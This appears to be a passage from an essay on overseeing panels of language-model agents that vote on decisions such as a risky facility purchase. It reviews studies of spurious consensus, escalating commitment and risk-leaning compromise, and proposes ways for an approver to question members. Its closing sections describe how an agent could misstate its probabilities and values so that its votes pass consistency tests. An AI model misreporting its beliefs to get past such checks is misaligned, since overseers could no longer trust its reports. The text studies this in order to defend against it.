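The atropine agents all want the patient to recover, and each thinks the drug will help. But their reasons contradict each other, so the approver can tell that most of them don't understand the drug and has good reason to give their votes less weight as evidence. A and B would oppose the purchase if they believed each other. Even so, a no in the third column isn't decisive. Babbage would still have invested in Ada's company on his own gloomier forecast, but he would have advised her to stay out of it.

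Wang and Yang also tried to measure contradictions automatically. Three copies of a model answered medical questions and then had one round of debate. On MedQA, the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other fell from 10.4 to 3.5 percent. But the average similarity between steps also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787, and it fell more on a set of questions with more answer options. The debate seems to have removed the visible conflict without giving the agents a common explanation. Part of the fall in contradictions may be an artefact, because the measure leaves out the roughly 15 percent of questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate.

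They got better results by requiring each agent to support every claim with a named medical fact and to state whether it agreed with a specific claim of another agent's. Similarity then rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during the debate, while contradictions fell only from 11.7 to 9.8 percent. An approver reading these transcripts would therefore see more open disagreement than after an ordinary debate, and could learn more from them.

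### Groups that agree too easily

Discussion can also produce agreement that has little to do with anyone's reasons. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each person with a copy of a DeepSeek model that started from that person's first answer. Among the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1 percent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the model groups in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode.

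The agents seem to agree for different reasons in the two modes. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, full agreement in chat mode dropped from 87 to 31 percent, which suggests that the agents were following one another. In reasoning mode it dropped only from 100 to 91 percent, so most of those agents had reached the same answer separately.

The agents were copies, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, so that the model couldn't rely on having seen the famous answer, the reasoning groups agreed 98.7 percent of the time, and 74.0 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

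Agents also usually abandoned their starting answers, keeping them only 34.6 percent of the time in chat mode and 17.1 percent in reasoning mode. A designer who gives subagents different beliefs in their instructions therefore can't assume they will keep them. But the Wason task can be solved by reasoning alone, and copies may keep different forecasts for longer when the information they have doesn't settle the question.

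Groups can even develop preferences that their members lack. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated copies of a model that meet in pairs, choose between two words, and earn points if their choices match. In one example with GPT-4o, the copies began with no real preference, but the group settled on one particular word in 63 percent of runs at the smallest group size and in every run at the largest. Unanimity in such a group would reflect how the copies interact more than what any of them preferred at the start.

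### Panels that make investments

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which a panel of language models approved a risky acquisition because its members held opposed beliefs. The closest is probably *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which adapted a classic study of people who put more money into failing investments. OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive who gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, learns five years later that the division has declined, and then divides another $20 million between the two. Deciding alone, the model gave the failing division an average of only $4.65 million.

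Barkett and colleagues then had two copies discuss the decision for three rounds. When one copy decided and the other only advised, they increased their commitment to the failing division in 115 of 249 runs. When the two decided jointly as equals, they did so in 249 of 251. I would be careful with the size of this gap, because the paper's averages for how the pairs divided the money are inconsistent. The agreement looks like a mistake the copies made together, not spurious unanimity, because they had the same information and the same employer.

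Other studies come near the subject without testing it:

- In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), ten copies of a small GPT model debate which five assets to buy.
- *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) has simulated company boards vote on 154 proposals, some of them deliberately flawed.
- *FinCom* (2026) presents a small investment committee in which each agent must either criticise the earlier reasoning or add new evidence for it.
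- *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how a model moves resources around a company, but leaves it to future work to make each of the model's advisers a separate instance.

In all of these, the members serve one company or investor. They don't compete for what it buys, as A and B do.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents different attitudes to risk. Pairs of Llama agents chose how far to venture into a predator's territory, on a scale from 1 to 9, with larger rewards further in. The game placed each pair halfway between its two choices. On their own, agents with cautious instructions went to 3.1 on average and agents with bold instructions went to 7.2. Pairs of one cautious and one bold agent averaged 5.9, further in than the midpoint of about 5.1. Across all the pairings, the more cautious agent shifted more towards its partner than the bolder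 one did, whereas in human pairs the bolder person shifted more. This is some evidence that joint decisions by such agents may lean towards risk, but neither agent in the game could veto the joint position.

The facility purchase would be easy to turn into an experiment. A researcher could give two copies of a model different projects and different evidence about the state, then count how often both vote to buy.

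### Question each member separately

Until someone runs such tests, an approver can question the members directly. The approver should ask each one, before it hears how the others mean to vote, for its probabilities, for what each outcome is worth to it, and for what would change its vote. In the facility purchase, honest members would answer like this:

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is state 1? | 80 percent | 20 percent |
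| What is each outcome worth to you? | 10 units in state 1, none in state 2, 6 if we don't buy | none in state 1, 10 units in state 2, 6 if we don't buy |
| What would change your vote? | learning that state 1 is less than 60 percent likely | learning that state 1 is more than 40 percent likely |

The answers in the last row serve as the shared-belief test, which this purchase fails. The answers in the first row differ widely, so the approver should next ask what each member has seen and pool the evidence. With the values in the second row, the approver can rerun the test using the owner's utility curve and work out what a single agent would choose.

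With language models, the answers can depend on which conversation the approver asks these questions in. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the other. But a copy's belief depends partly on its own reasoning, so a fresh conversation may give the belief of another copy. The approver can avoid this by saving the member's conversation just before it votes and asking each question several times, each time in a separate continuation. Smolin and Wilder did much the same in their experiment. They also found that for the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

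The approver can then check whether the answers fit the votes. If A really gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 and values every unit equally, it should vote for a facility worth 8 units to the winner, because it expects 6.4, and against one worth 7, because it expects 5.6. If it votes for both, its vote doesn't follow from the probability and values it stated.

Yamin and colleagues developed more general tests for models that answer many questions with known outcomes. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about the outcome, its decisions shouldn't improve a prediction that already uses that probability, and they should shift in the matching direction as the probability rises. The researchers ran the tests on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained some information that the stated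 probabilities left out. Adding the decisions reduced prediction error by an average of about 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. The stated probabilities were therefore close, but not identical, to the probabilities the models acted on.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A member may produce its explanation only after it has settled on an answer, as the mismatched medical rationales suggest. Okada and colleagues had their agents state how much credit or blame they deserved after each round, but these statements were almost no help in predicting how much an agent would compromise. They warn against relying on such reports for oversight.

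Deliberate misreporting is harder to catch, and Yamin and colleagues say that their tests can't rule it out. Over many cases, the tests would catch a member that always claimed the odds were even, because its votes would predict outcomes better than its statements did. But a member that always stated exactly half of its real probability would pass both tests. Anyone could double the stated figure to get the real one, so the member's decisions would add no information, and they would still rise and fall with the stated figure.

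If the approver knew this member's values, changing the size of the facility would expose it, because it would state 0.4 and still vote for a purchase that makes sense only above 0.6. So a member that wants the purchase to go through has to misstate its values as well. Suppose A claims, as in Duffie's objection, that the odds are even but a unit is worth more to it in state 1. No change to the offer will reveal that this is false. If B also claims even odds but says a unit is worth more to it in the other state, the facility purchase passes the shared-belief test.

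If a designer wrote down A's goal and it values a unit equally in both states, we can reject A's story immediately. If A's goals came from training and nobody wrote them down, we have only the values A reports, and A has a reason to misstate them.
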